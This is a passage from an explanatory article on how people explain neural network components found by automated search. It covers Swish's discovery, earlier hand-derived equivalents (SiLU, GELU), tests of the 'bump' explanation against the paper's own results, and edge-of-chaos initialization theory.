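# Explaining neural network components after automated search found them, from Swish to Lion

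## What a searched component is and how to test an explanation of it

A searched component is a part of a neural network, or of its training procedure, that a program picked from a large set of candidates because it scored well in trials. Programs have searched for network designs since at least the late 1980s, but the practice drew wide attention only after Zoph and Le published a search that used reinforcement learning in 2017. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) report that more than a thousand papers appeared in the two years before their survey. The searched components that people later studied include Swish, an activation function; several designs for the repeated cells of image networks; and Lion, an optimizer.

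A search of this kind returns a formula or a diagram, and a score, but no reasons why the component works. People supply those later, when they already know how well it performs, which makes their explanation post hoc. An explanation that fits a known result is easy to produce, and a wrong one may fit as well as a right one. Much of deep learning is in the same position, even where no search was used. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

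### Networks, cells and optimizers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The curve has to bend somewhere, because if it were a straight line, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The standard choice is ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

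People who build image networks usually design a small graph of operations, called a cell, and repeat it many times to form the network, instead of arranging every layer by hand. Typical operations are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and pooling, which summarizes neighbouring values.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the network does on example data, and its gradient gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Its simplest form is gradient descent,

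$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Other optimizers average recent gradients or rescale them. Some apply a sign update, which keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so that every weight moves by the same amount.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient while a network trains, and that experiments on networks are unusually easy to design and repeat. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because the parts interact in ways that are not obvious from the equations.

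### How a search works

People begin by fixing the search space, the set of candidates that the program may build. A search strategy proposes candidates from that set, and some estimate of performance scores each proposal. For whole architectures White and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

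For each architecture $a$ in the space $A$, the search finds the weights $w$ that do best on the training data. It then keeps the architecture with the lowest loss on validation data, which is not used in training. Fully training every candidate would take far too much compute, so searches commonly use a proxy task, a small training run used in place of the full one.

A toy search for an activation function fills two slots from the list 0, x, −x and 2x, and joins them by taking the larger, adding or multiplying. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formulas, some of which describe the same curve. The space includes ReLU, as max(x, 0), the absolute value, as max(x, −x), and the square, as x · x. It doesn't include the S-shaped curves that older networks used, so the search can't find them. The program trains a small image classifier with each formula for five minutes, always at the same learning rate,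 and keeps the formula with the highest validation accuracy. Suppose the winner is max(2x, 0), a ReLU with double the slope.

The result of a search depends a good deal on the search space. Common spaces for architectures hold anything from a few thousand to more than $10^{20}$ candidates, according to White and colleagues, and most of the popular ones are inspired by hand-designed networks. A small space full of hand-picked options makes a good result easy to find but a truly new one unlikely. So a winning component may be good because of the search, or because people left few bad candidates in the space.

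### Three questions about a winner

Someone who asks why max(2x, 0) "works" might want any of three explanations. A selection explanation covers why the search chose the component. A behaviour explanation describes what the component does, such as which problem an optimizer solves. An advantage explanation covers why the component outperforms close alternatives.

For the toy winner, algebra settles the behaviour. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,h(W_1 x)$, where $h(z) = \max(2z, 0) = 2\max(z, 0)$. Write $V = 2W_2$, and the same network becomes $f(x) = V\max(W_1 x, 0)$, an ordinary ReLU network. Training differs a little. The gradient with respect to $W_2$ is twice the gradient with respect to $V$, and any change in $W_2$ changes $V$ by double the amount, so a step of gradient descent gives

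$$\Delta V = 2\,\Delta W_2 = -2\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = -4\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}.$$

The winner is therefore a ReLU network whose last layer starts with doubled weights and learns at four times the rate.

This describes the formula's behaviour completely, but it doesn't explain why the search chose the formula or why it would be better than ReLU. Suppose the shared learning rate was too low for plain ReLU to get far in five minutes, and the formula won because it learned faster. At a higher shared rate, the doubled curve might have been unstable and another formula might have won, although the algebra would be the same. The formula may not be better than ReLU at all, since a ReLU network given the same starting weights and the same learning rate in its last layer will match its results in every run.

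Real papers confuse these questions too, often by treating a true description of what a method does as an explanation of why it performs better. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a series of published gains that researchers had credited to new network architectures. Melis and colleagues later showed that the gains came from better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. With equal tuning, a barely modified LSTM, a network design from 1997, performed best.

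### Prediction and accommodation

Even when an explanation addresses the right question and fits every known result, it is unclear how much the fit should count. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They say a theory accommodates a result if its author built it to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without having been built to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell, who held that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

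A thought experiment by Patrick Maher illustrates the intuition behind Whewell's view. An onlooker watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. A forecaster writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory on the same evidence, yet most people would trust the forecaster far more about the last toss. Maher argues that the forecaster probably has a reliable method, because the probability of 99 lucky guesses in a row is $(1/2)^{99}$.

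Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the difference in overfitting. Data contain noise. A theory flexible enough to pass through every data point follows the noise as well, and will often do worse on the next batch of data than a stiffer theory that missed a few points. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out a price for flexibility. If a model $M$ has $k$ adjustable parameters and $L(M)$ is its best-fitting version, then

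$$\log \Pr(\text{Data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

estimates how accurate the model will be on new data. A model with two parameters and a log-likelihood of −50 scores −52. Another with ten parameters fits better, at −45, but scores −55, and one should expect it to predict worse.

The philosophers then imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from an early portion of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the argument, knowing this history adds nothing if one can compute and compare the two theories' Akaike scores. If one cannot see the theories, or does not know how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and there is no such evidence for Annie. On this view, successful prediction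 matters only as evidence of careful fitting when nobody can inspect the fitting directly.

Most explanations of network components are of this uninspectable kind, because they are given in words and their free parameters can't be counted. The explainer still has many properties to choose from. An activation function has a slope at zero, a lowest point, an upper limit or none, and a degree of smoothness, among others, and an explanation may credit any of these. Suppose there are ten such yes-or-no properties, and each independently has an even chance of differing between two curves. The chance that at least one of them distinguishes the winner from a given rival is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or more than 99.9 per cent, so anyone who looks for a distinguishing feature will almost certainly find one, whether or not it matters.

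Known results can still support a theory. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn of tickets. If you draw from it many times, putting each ticket back, and find that a certain fraction are black, you can infer that roughly that fraction of the tickets in the urn are black. You built the hypothesis from the data, yet the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo makes a similar point with the average test score of a class, which is calculated from the students' scores but could hardly fit them if it were false. Astronomers also knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit before general relativity accounted for it. Elie Zahar still counted the drift as novel evidence because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory.

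Theorems are a cleaner case still. If a mathematician proves that an optimizer solves a certain problem, the result is just as true ten years after the optimizer's discovery as it would have been the day before. What can remain doubtful is its bearing on practice. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used optimizer. It includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, whose loss surfaces are bowl-shaped, although the paper's main business was neural networks, whose loss surfaces are not. (The proof also turned out to be wrong.)

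John Worrall's position accommodates both camps. He argues that a theory usually has a core and some free parameters. The wave theory of light, for example, does not by itself fix the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist calculates it from the pattern of bright and dark fringes in an experiment. Those fringes then support the theory with that wavelength filled in, but only for someone who already has grounds to accept the wave theory. A further result that follows with no new adjustment also supports the core. For Worrall, it matters whether the result was needed to build the theory, not when anyone learned of it. A novel prediction in this sense is any consequence of an explanation, provided that the consequence could have turned out false and nobody used it to build the explanation, even if the evidence comes from an old experiment.

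### Hypotheses that arrive after the results

Readers often cannot tell which results an author used. One practice that keeps them from knowing is HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. The social psychologist Kerr (1998) named it in *HARKing* and defined it as presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if it had come before them. He listed twelve possible harms. For example, a chance result may become a theory that is hard to get rid of, and readers may never learn what failed. He suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits, but conceded that the question was open.

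Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, thinks the charge is mostly misplaced. His example is a researcher who finds that students who ate an apple a day were in a better mood, and then learns from the literature that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it. The researcher formed the hypothesis after seeing the result, but the grounds for it come from the literature rather than the experiment. A reader can therefore judge how plausible the hypothesis is without the result, and then count the result as evidence. Kerr had considered this kind of reply and doubted that anyone who knows an outcome can reconstruct how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Rubin answers that readers can check published reasoning, whatever biases its author may have.

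That answer works well for apples, but it requires an established theory from which to deduce the hypothesis. Deep learning has few such theories, so a late explanation of an activation function is more likely to rely on the result it explains.

According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), HARKing in machine learning can take the form of trying various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe researchers who alter a network by trial and error until the score improves, after which "an explanation is forged". They consider HARKing a danger in automated search because search methods are complicated and many papers skip ablation studies, which remove parts of a system one at a time to find out which of them matter. Explaining a searched component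 need not deceive anyone, since everybody knows that the component came before the explanation. But fit is still a problem at two stages, because the search program fits the component to the benchmark and a person then fits the explanation to the component.

Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint does not depend on timing. They argue that papers present speculation as explanation, and that later papers repeat it as fact. One of their examples is batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. Its inventors said that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals during training, but never specified how to measure the change. Other authors then treated the idea as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to the same fault in their own papers. They also grant that strict standards can delay useful work. A breakthrough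 paper on image classification proposed several techniques without ablations, and some turned out to be unnecessary, but the extra experiments were perhaps not worth the delay. They advise authors to ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

### Four tests, and a question that comes before them

A component's advantage needs explaining only if it is real. The best score among many candidates is biased upwards, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a correction. If fifty activation functions are equally good, but their measured accuracies vary by chance in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the top score will on average be about 0.45 points above the true accuracy. With a thousand candidates, the gap is about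 0.65 points. Either gap could be mistaken for a real improvement. The remedy is to retrain the winner from new random starts and measure it on data the search never used, alongside rivals tuned equally carefully.

If the advantage survives, the next test is whether it disappears when somebody removes the cause that the explanation names. In the toy case, the cause is the last layer's larger starting weights and faster learning, so if somebody halves those weights and quarters that learning rate, max(2x, 0) must perform exactly as ReLU does. For real components, somebody has to run the experiment, and removing the cause rarely leaves everything else unchanged. Flattening a dip in a curve, for example, also alters its slope and average output. Even Lipton and Steinhardt, who urge authors to do more ablations, call them neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The removal test also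 works for explanations of why a search selected a component, but there the experimenter changes a feature of the search. If a low shared learning rate explains the toy search's choice, a second search at a higher rate should choose differently.

The rival test is whether the explanation distinguishes the component from close rivals that do worse. For example, max(2x, 0) outputs zero for every negative input, but so does ReLU, so this property cannot explain why one beats the other. Often this test requires only looking at the candidates that lost, with no new experiment.

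An explanation should also predict results in settings that its author did not use to build it. Under gradient descent, the doubled curve makes the last layer learn four times as fast. A sign update ignores the size of a gradient, so the toy account predicts that the layer will learn only twice as fast under that optimizer. Someone who knew only that the doubled curve scored well would have no reason to expect either number.

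The most demanding test is whether the explanation led to a better component that nobody had already found another way. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that equally accurate explanations can differ in how much they help improve performance. A true explanation can fail this test, as the toy one does. It suggests trying a higher learning rate in the last layer, which is sensible advice but requires neither the search nor the algebra.

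## How Swish was found and first explained (2017)

By 2017, ReLU had been the default activation function for years. Researchers had designed many alternatives by hand, but their gains varied from one network to the next and none replaced ReLU. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) automated the search for a replacement, using the reinforcement learning method that Zoph and Le had just used to design whole architectures.

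### The search

The program builds its candidates from core units. A core unit takes two numbers, passes each through a function of one input (a unary function) and joins the results with a function of two inputs (a binary function):

$$b(u_1(x_1),\, u_2(x_2)).$$

In the simplest case, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both the pre-activation $x$, the weighted sum that the activation function receives. Longer formulas feed the output of one core unit into another. The search could choose from about two dozen unary functions, including $x$, $|x|$, $x^2$, $\sin x$, $\tanh x$, $\max(x, 0)$ and the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Some of these contained a number β that the network learns along with its weights. The ten or so binary functions included addition, multiplication, the maximum and the product $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$.

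Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$, needs only one core unit, which combines $u_1 = \beta x$ and $u_2 = x$ using the product $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$. So people had already put its main ingredient, a sigmoid that scales another signal, in the search space before the search began. With all the available functions, one core unit allows roughly 25 × 25 × 10 formulas, or about 6,000, many of them duplicates.

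When the search space was small, the program tested every formula by training a network with it. The largest spaces held around $10^{12}$ formulas, so a second neural network, the controller, proposed candidates. It built each formula one component at a time, using its previous choice as input for the next. The controller's reward was the validation accuracy of a network trained with the finished formula, so over many trials it learned to propose formulas that gave high accuracy.

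The proxy task was always to train ResNet-20, a small 20-layer image network, for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged that this might favour functions that suit only small networks.

The best formulas were simple, with only one or two core units. Complicated ones did consistently worse, perhaps because they are harder to train. Most of the best formulas also passed the raw $x$ into the last binary function, as ReLU does. Formulas with a division usually failed because the output explodes when the denominator is near zero. Sines and cosines appeared more often than one would expect from the hand-designed functions of the time.

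The researchers then put the eight best new functions into three much larger networks, trained each combination five times and reported the median accuracy. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. The second column, worked out from the formulas' derivatives, shows whether each function is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction.

| Function | Monotonic? | CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
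|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | yes | 93.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 83.7 |
| x·σ(βx) (Swish) | no | 94.5 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
| max(x, σ(x)) | yes | 94.3 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 84.2 |
| cos(x) − x | yes | 94.1 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| min(x, sin(x)) | no | 94.0 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| arctan(x)² − x | yes | 93.9 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 83.1 |
| max(x, tanh(x)) | yes | 93.9 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| sinc(x) + x | depends on the scale of sinc | 91.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
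| x·arsinh(x)² | yes | 85.1 | 52.8 | 70.6 | 68.1 |

The last two functions had done well on the proxy task but failed on the larger networks. The researchers counted the other six as succeeding there too, although min(x, sin(x)) scored more than nine points below ReLU in the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Only Swish and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all three networks on both datasets.

The program produced a shortlist, and people made the final choice. They chose Swish over max(x, σ(x)) because Swish had generalized better in early experiments, although max(x, σ(x)) performed better in two of the three CIFAR-100 networks. An explanation of why Swish was selected has to cover that decision as well as the search.

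### The shape of the curve

Swish is ReLU with a soft switch. ReLU multiplies $x$ by 1 if $x$ is positive and by 0 otherwise, while Swish multiplies it by a number that moves smoothly from 0 to 1. How abruptly it moves depends on β. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, and Swish becomes the straight line $x/2$. As β goes to infinity the sigmoid turns into a step, and Swish becomes ReLU. Its derivative is

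$$f'(x) = \sigma(\beta x) + \beta x\,\sigma(\beta x)\,(1 - \sigma(\beta x)).$$

Unlike ReLU, Swish dips below zero for negative inputs and then comes back up towards zero. For β = 1 the bottom of the dip is where $f'(x) = 0$. Dividing by $\sigma(x)$, which is never zero, leaves $1 + x(1 - \sigma(x)) = 0$, and since $1 - \sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^x)$, this becomes

$$1 + x + e^x = 0.$$

The solution is $x_0 \approx -1.278$. At that point $e^{x_0} = -1 - x_0$, so

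$$f(x_0) = x_0 \cdot \frac{e^{x_0}}{1 + e^{x_0}} = x_0 \cdot \frac{-1 - x_0}{-x_0} = 1 + x_0 \approx -0.278.$$

The location and depth of Swish's minimum have the same decimals because they differ by exactly 1. In *Swish function and a Swiss mathematician*, Cook noticed the coincidence, thought at first that he had mixed up the two numbers, and then proved that the difference is exact.

For other positive values of β nothing new has to be computed. Writing $f_\beta$ for Swish with a given β,

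$$f_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\, f_1(\beta x),$$

so the dip sits at −1.278/β and is 0.278/β deep. The same identity bears on whether a network gains anything by learning β. Ramachandran and colleagues looked at the values that one trained network had settled on, found them spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1, and took this as a sign that the network was using the extra flexibility. But a network with β fixed at 1 can compute the same thing if it multiplies the weights leading into a unit by β and divides the weights leading out of it by β. If a learned β helps, then, it helps because training goes differently, much as with the doubled ReLU of the toy search.

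### Two earlier proposals by hand

Two groups had already arrived at this curve, or very nearly, without a search. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Bridging Nonlinearities and Stochastic Regularizers with Gaussian Error Linear Units*, started from dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout ignores the size of the signal it removes. They wanted a version that keeps large inputs more often than small ones, so they kept an input $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and otherwise replaced it with zero. The average result is

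$$\Phi(x) \cdot x + (1 - \Phi(x)) \cdot 0 = x\,\Phi(x),$$

which they named GELU. The curve $\Phi$ looks much like a sigmoid, and a later version of their paper gives $x \cdot \sigma(1.702x)$ as a quick approximation. That is Swish with β = 1.702.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ itself. In the version of their paper submitted to the 2017 ICLR conference, they call it the SiLU and report that it did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, credits them with coining the name.

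The second proposal came from reinforcement learning. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, derived $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns an energy to every pattern of inputs. Each hidden unit is either on or off. A unit with input $z$ is on with probability $\sigma(z)$ and lowers the energy by $z$ when it is on, so on average it lowers the energy by $z \cdot \sigma(z)$. They called the function SiL and tested it in programs that learn to play games. In a hard variant of Tetris, networks with SiL units averaged 214 points over ten runs, and networks with ReLU units averaged 191. Networks that used the derivative of SiL as their activation function averaged 263.

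The two derivations start from very different ideas, but both calculate the average output of a random switch that is more likely to be on when its input is large. The calculations differ only in the curve that gives the probability of the switch being on. Neither derivation implies that a network will classify photographs more accurately with the averaged switch than with ReLU, so both groups had to test this experimentally.

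In their revised paper of 27 October 2017, Ramachandran and colleagues state that Swish with β = 1 is the same function as SiL. The first version, posted earlier that month under the title *Swish: a Self-Gated Activation Function*, apparently did not cite the SiL work. The formula already existed, so the search contributed a comparison with thousands of other formulas under equal conditions. Follow-up experiments then tested it on much larger networks than the earlier groups had used.

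### Results on ImageNet and in translation

Those larger tests used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, and five networks built around ReLU. Two of them, MobileNet and Mobile NASNet-A, are small enough for phones. An earlier search had chosen the cell of NASNet-A. Ramachandran and colleagues swapped the activation function in each network, tried three learning rates for each function and kept the best. They trained every version for as long as the ReLU version needed to converge, which if anything favours ReLU.

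For translation, they trained the Transformer, a network design for language, to translate English into German and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Besides ReLU, the comparison included several hand-designed functions. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, is a smooth curve that always rises and stays above zero. PReLU is ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, with the median where there were three runs, and BLEU on the 2014 test set.

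| Function | MobileNet | Mobile NASNet-A | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 72.0 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 27.8 |
| PReLU | 74.2 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 27.7 |
| Softplus | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 23.6 |
| GELU | 73.5 | 74.6 (one run) | 77.7 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 27.3 |
| Swish, β = 1 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 28.0 |
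| Swish, learned β | 74.2 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 27.6 |

Swish beats ReLU in every image network here. The gain is 2.2 points on MobileNet and 0.1 on Inception-v4. On the two networks with repeated runs, the worst Swish run was better than the best ReLU run, so the gap there is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on Inception-v4 comes from single runs and is smaller than the spread between repeated ReLU runs on the other networks. In translation, Swish with β = 1 was slightly ahead of ReLU on all four test sets, while Swish with a learned β fell behind ReLU on two of them.

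Swish's advantage over ReLU is real, at least for image networks of that period, and is largest in the small ones. Its advantage over similar functions is much less certain. Ramachandran and colleagues found that Swish beat GELU on eight of nine models and tied with it on the ninth, but Hendrycks and Gimpel had ranked GELU above $x \cdot \sigma(x)$.

In later comparisons, other functions did better than Swish. *Is it Time to Swish?* (2018) compared 21 activation functions on eight language tasks and found that penalized tanh, a little-known function, performed most stably. Penalized tanh is a monotonic S-shaped curve, flattened for negative inputs. In *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization*, Bingham (2023) repeated the exhaustive search on a simple space of formulas, testing them on a Wide ResNet. Several of the functions he found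 consistently beat both ReLU and Swish, and the best of them, arctan(x)·min(x, 0), is also monotonic. Swish sometimes made training stall in repeated trials.

### The bump

Ramachandran and colleagues drew two conclusions about why Swish works, the first of which concerns gradients. ReLU has a derivative of 1 for positive inputs, so a gradient passes back through an active unit without shrinking, and many researchers had credited ReLU's success to this. The derivative of Swish with β = 1 is one half at zero and stays below 1 until the input reaches about 1.28. Since Swish networks train well anyway, the team inferred that preserving gradients may no longer be a distinct advantage in modern architectures.

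This inference is sound, because networks that succeed without a property do not need it, whatever the reason for their success. But it applies only to networks like the ones in the experiments, most of which had other aids to training, such as normalization layers or shortcuts around layers. Swish also gives up only part of the property, since its derivative approaches 1 for large positive inputs.

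They also concluded that the dip in Swish, which they called a non-monotonic "bump", is an important aspect of the function. This is an advantage explanation. They considered the bump the most striking difference between Swish and ReLU, and found that a large share of the pre-activations in a trained network fell between −5 and 0, where the bump lies. Unlike the inference about gradients, this explanation has to pass the rival test, which here means comparing Swish with functions that lack a bump.

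Hendrycks and Gimpel had already suggested in 2016 that curvature and non-monotonicity might help GELU networks approximate complicated functions. Elfwing and colleagues explained the curve's dip differently. A unit's output can go no lower than −0.278, and the derivative there is zero, so training stops lowering the output at that point. They described this minimum as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights. By the end of 2017 the dip had three explanations, all compatible with the curve's good results.

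Secondary literature nevertheless repeated the bump explanation. For example, *A survey on recently proposed activation functions for Deep Learning* (2022) restates the argument about pre-activations and concludes that "because of this intuition, Swish is able to outperform other monotonic activation functions". Lipton and Steinhardt had already complained that conjectures come to be accepted as fact in this way.

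The count of pre-activations between −5 and 0 is weak evidence. For β = 1, Swish decreases until its input reaches −1.278 and increases after that, so only inputs below −1.278 fall on the part of the curve that makes it non-monotonic. If pre-activations followed a standard normal distribution, half of them would lie between −5 and 0, but only about 10 per cent would lie below −1.278. The count also does not distinguish Swish from ReLU, because about half the inputs of a ReLU network would be negative under the same assumption.

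The paper's own tables contain better evidence, because several of the rivals have no bump. The function max(x, σ(x)) is monotonic, came out of the same search, and beat Swish on CIFAR-100 in the Wide ResNet (78.6 against 78.0 per cent) and the DenseNet (84.2 against 83.9). At least five of the eight functions on the shortlist are monotonic, so the search had no strong preference for a bump. Softplus roughly matched Swish on Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 and beat it on Inception-v4. On MobileNet, where Swish had its largest gain over ReLU, PReLU gained just as much. (PReLU is monotonic as long as its learned slope does not turn negative.)

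Softplus, which has no bump, trailed Swish on both phone-sized networks, and in translation it scored 23.6 BLEU against 28.0 for Swish with β = 1. These results could be cited as evidence that the bump helps, but the lack of a bump cannot be the whole cause of the translation result, because ReLU and PReLU have no bump either and translated almost as well as Swish. Softplus also differs from the other three functions in that its output is always positive, and is about 0.69 for an input of zero.

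GELU has a bump about 0.17 deep, yet it did worse than ReLU on Inception-v3, on Inception-v4 and in translation. So a bump is not enough to beat ReLU, and the monotonic rivals show that a function can match Swish in some networks without a bump.

These results don't rule out a benefit from the bump. The other activation functions also differ from Swish in smoothness, average output and slope, and any of these differences could hide a small benefit. Many of the gaps in results are only a few tenths of a point, and some come from single runs. The bump might help only in small networks, though PReLU's result on MobileNet counts against that.

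A cleaner control would leave Swish unchanged above −1.278 and hold it at −0.278 for every lower input. This function is monotonic, and it has no corner at the join because the slope of Swish is zero there. It agrees with Swish on about 90 per cent of normally distributed inputs and differs only where Swish rises back toward zero as the input falls. If the bump is responsible for Swish's advantage, networks with the flattened curve should lose that advantage. Ramachandran and colleagues did not include this experiment.

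## Later theories of Swish and the functions that tested them (2018–2026)

The bump explanation came from looking at the curve. In 2018 three statisticians at Oxford derived a different one mathematically. It describes what a deep network does to its inputs before training, while its weights are still random, and it gives formulas that anyone can check. Such a derivation was unusual, and even three years later Lederer (2021) observed in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* that arguments for particular functions often rest on "heuristics and anecdotal evidence".

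### The edge of chaos

Take a plain network, with fully connected layers of $N$ units and no shortcuts or normalization. Draw each weight at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Each unit also adds a constant, called a bias, drawn with variance $\sigma_b^2$. A pre-activation is then a sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide layer it is close to normally distributed. One number, the variance $q$, describes the signal that a given input produces in a layer. If $\varphi$ is the activation function and $Z$ a standard normal variable, the variance in the next layer is

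$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E\big[\varphi(\sqrt{q_l}\, Z)^2\big].$$

ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the expectation is $q_l/2$. The variance stays the same from layer to layer when $\sigma_b = 0$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. Larger weights make the signal grow exponentially with depth, and smaller ones make it shrink toward zero.

A steady signal is useless if every input produces the same one. Suppose two inputs both have variance $q$ and their signals have correlation $c_l$ in layer $l$. In the next layer the correlation is

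$$c_{l+1} = f(c_l) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E\big[\varphi(\sqrt{q}\,Z_1)\,\varphi\big(\sqrt{q}\,(c_l Z_1 + \sqrt{1-c_l^2}\,Z_2)\big)\big]}{q},$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Identical inputs stay identical, so $f(1) = 1$. For nearly identical inputs, each layer multiplies the gap $1 - c$ by roughly the slope of $f$ at 1, which is

$$f'(1) = \sigma_w^2\, E\big[\varphi'(\sqrt{q}\,Z)^2\big].$$

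If the slope is 0.9, fifty layers shrink the gap to about half a per cent of its original size. The network then gives almost the same output for every photograph, which leaves little signal for gradient descent. If the slope is above 1, small differences grow until similar photographs have unrelated outputs. The boundary between the two regimes, where $\sigma_w^2 \cdot E[\varphi'(\sqrt{q}\,Z)^2] = 1$, is called the edge of chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed in 2017 that deep networks should be initialized there.

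### Why a corner loses information

The gap between two inputs still closes on the edge of chaos, only more slowly. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how slowly for ReLU. Write $g = 1 - c$. When $g$ is small,

$$g_{l+1} \approx g_l - s\, g_l^{3/2}, \qquad s = \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{3\pi} \approx 0.30,$$

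and after many layers the gap is about $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$. The same three researchers worked out the rate for smooth functions in a second paper, *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019). There the loss per layer is proportional to $g^2$:

$$g_{l+1} \approx g_l - \frac{g_l^2}{\beta_q}, \qquad \beta_q = \frac{2\,E[\varphi'(\sqrt{q}\,Z)^2]}{q\,E[\varphi''(\sqrt{q}\,Z)^2]},$$

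so the gap shrinks as $\beta_q/l$.

The difference comes from ReLU's corner at zero. In some units the two inputs fall on opposite sides of the corner, so they get different slopes however close they are. The share of such units falls only with the square root of the gap, which gives the power 3/2. On a smooth curve, nearby inputs always get nearly the same slope.

The effect is large in very deep networks. If two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 pass through 200 layers of a ReLU network, the formula gives a final correlation of about 0.999. In a network with tanh, an older S-shaped function, $\beta_q$ is about 50 when $\sigma_b = 0.05$, and the final correlation is about 0.8.

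In 2018, Hayou and colleagues said they had provided a "theoretical grounding" for the good results of Swish. They argued that a small enough $\sigma_b$ makes a Swish network on the edge of chaos lose information as slowly as one likes, and they published a table of suitable initial weights. They partly withdrew this argument in the appendix to the 2019 paper. Swish has no usable points on the edge when $\sigma_b$ is small but positive, because the variance settles at a lower value than they had assumed in the calculation. The slower $1/l$ rate still applies to Swish where an edge exists.

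The correction affects the published weights. One entry in the 2018 table is $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_w = 1.718$, with a variance of 0.44. Putting these numbers into the edge condition gives about 0.97 instead of 1. That is close enough for a few dozen layers, but over 200 layers a factor of 0.97 per layer would remove nearly all of the gap.

### Tests in plain networks

The theory predicts results that nobody used to build it. Deep networks initialized away from the edge should fail to train, and smooth functions other than Swish should also beat ReLU, by a margin that grows with depth.

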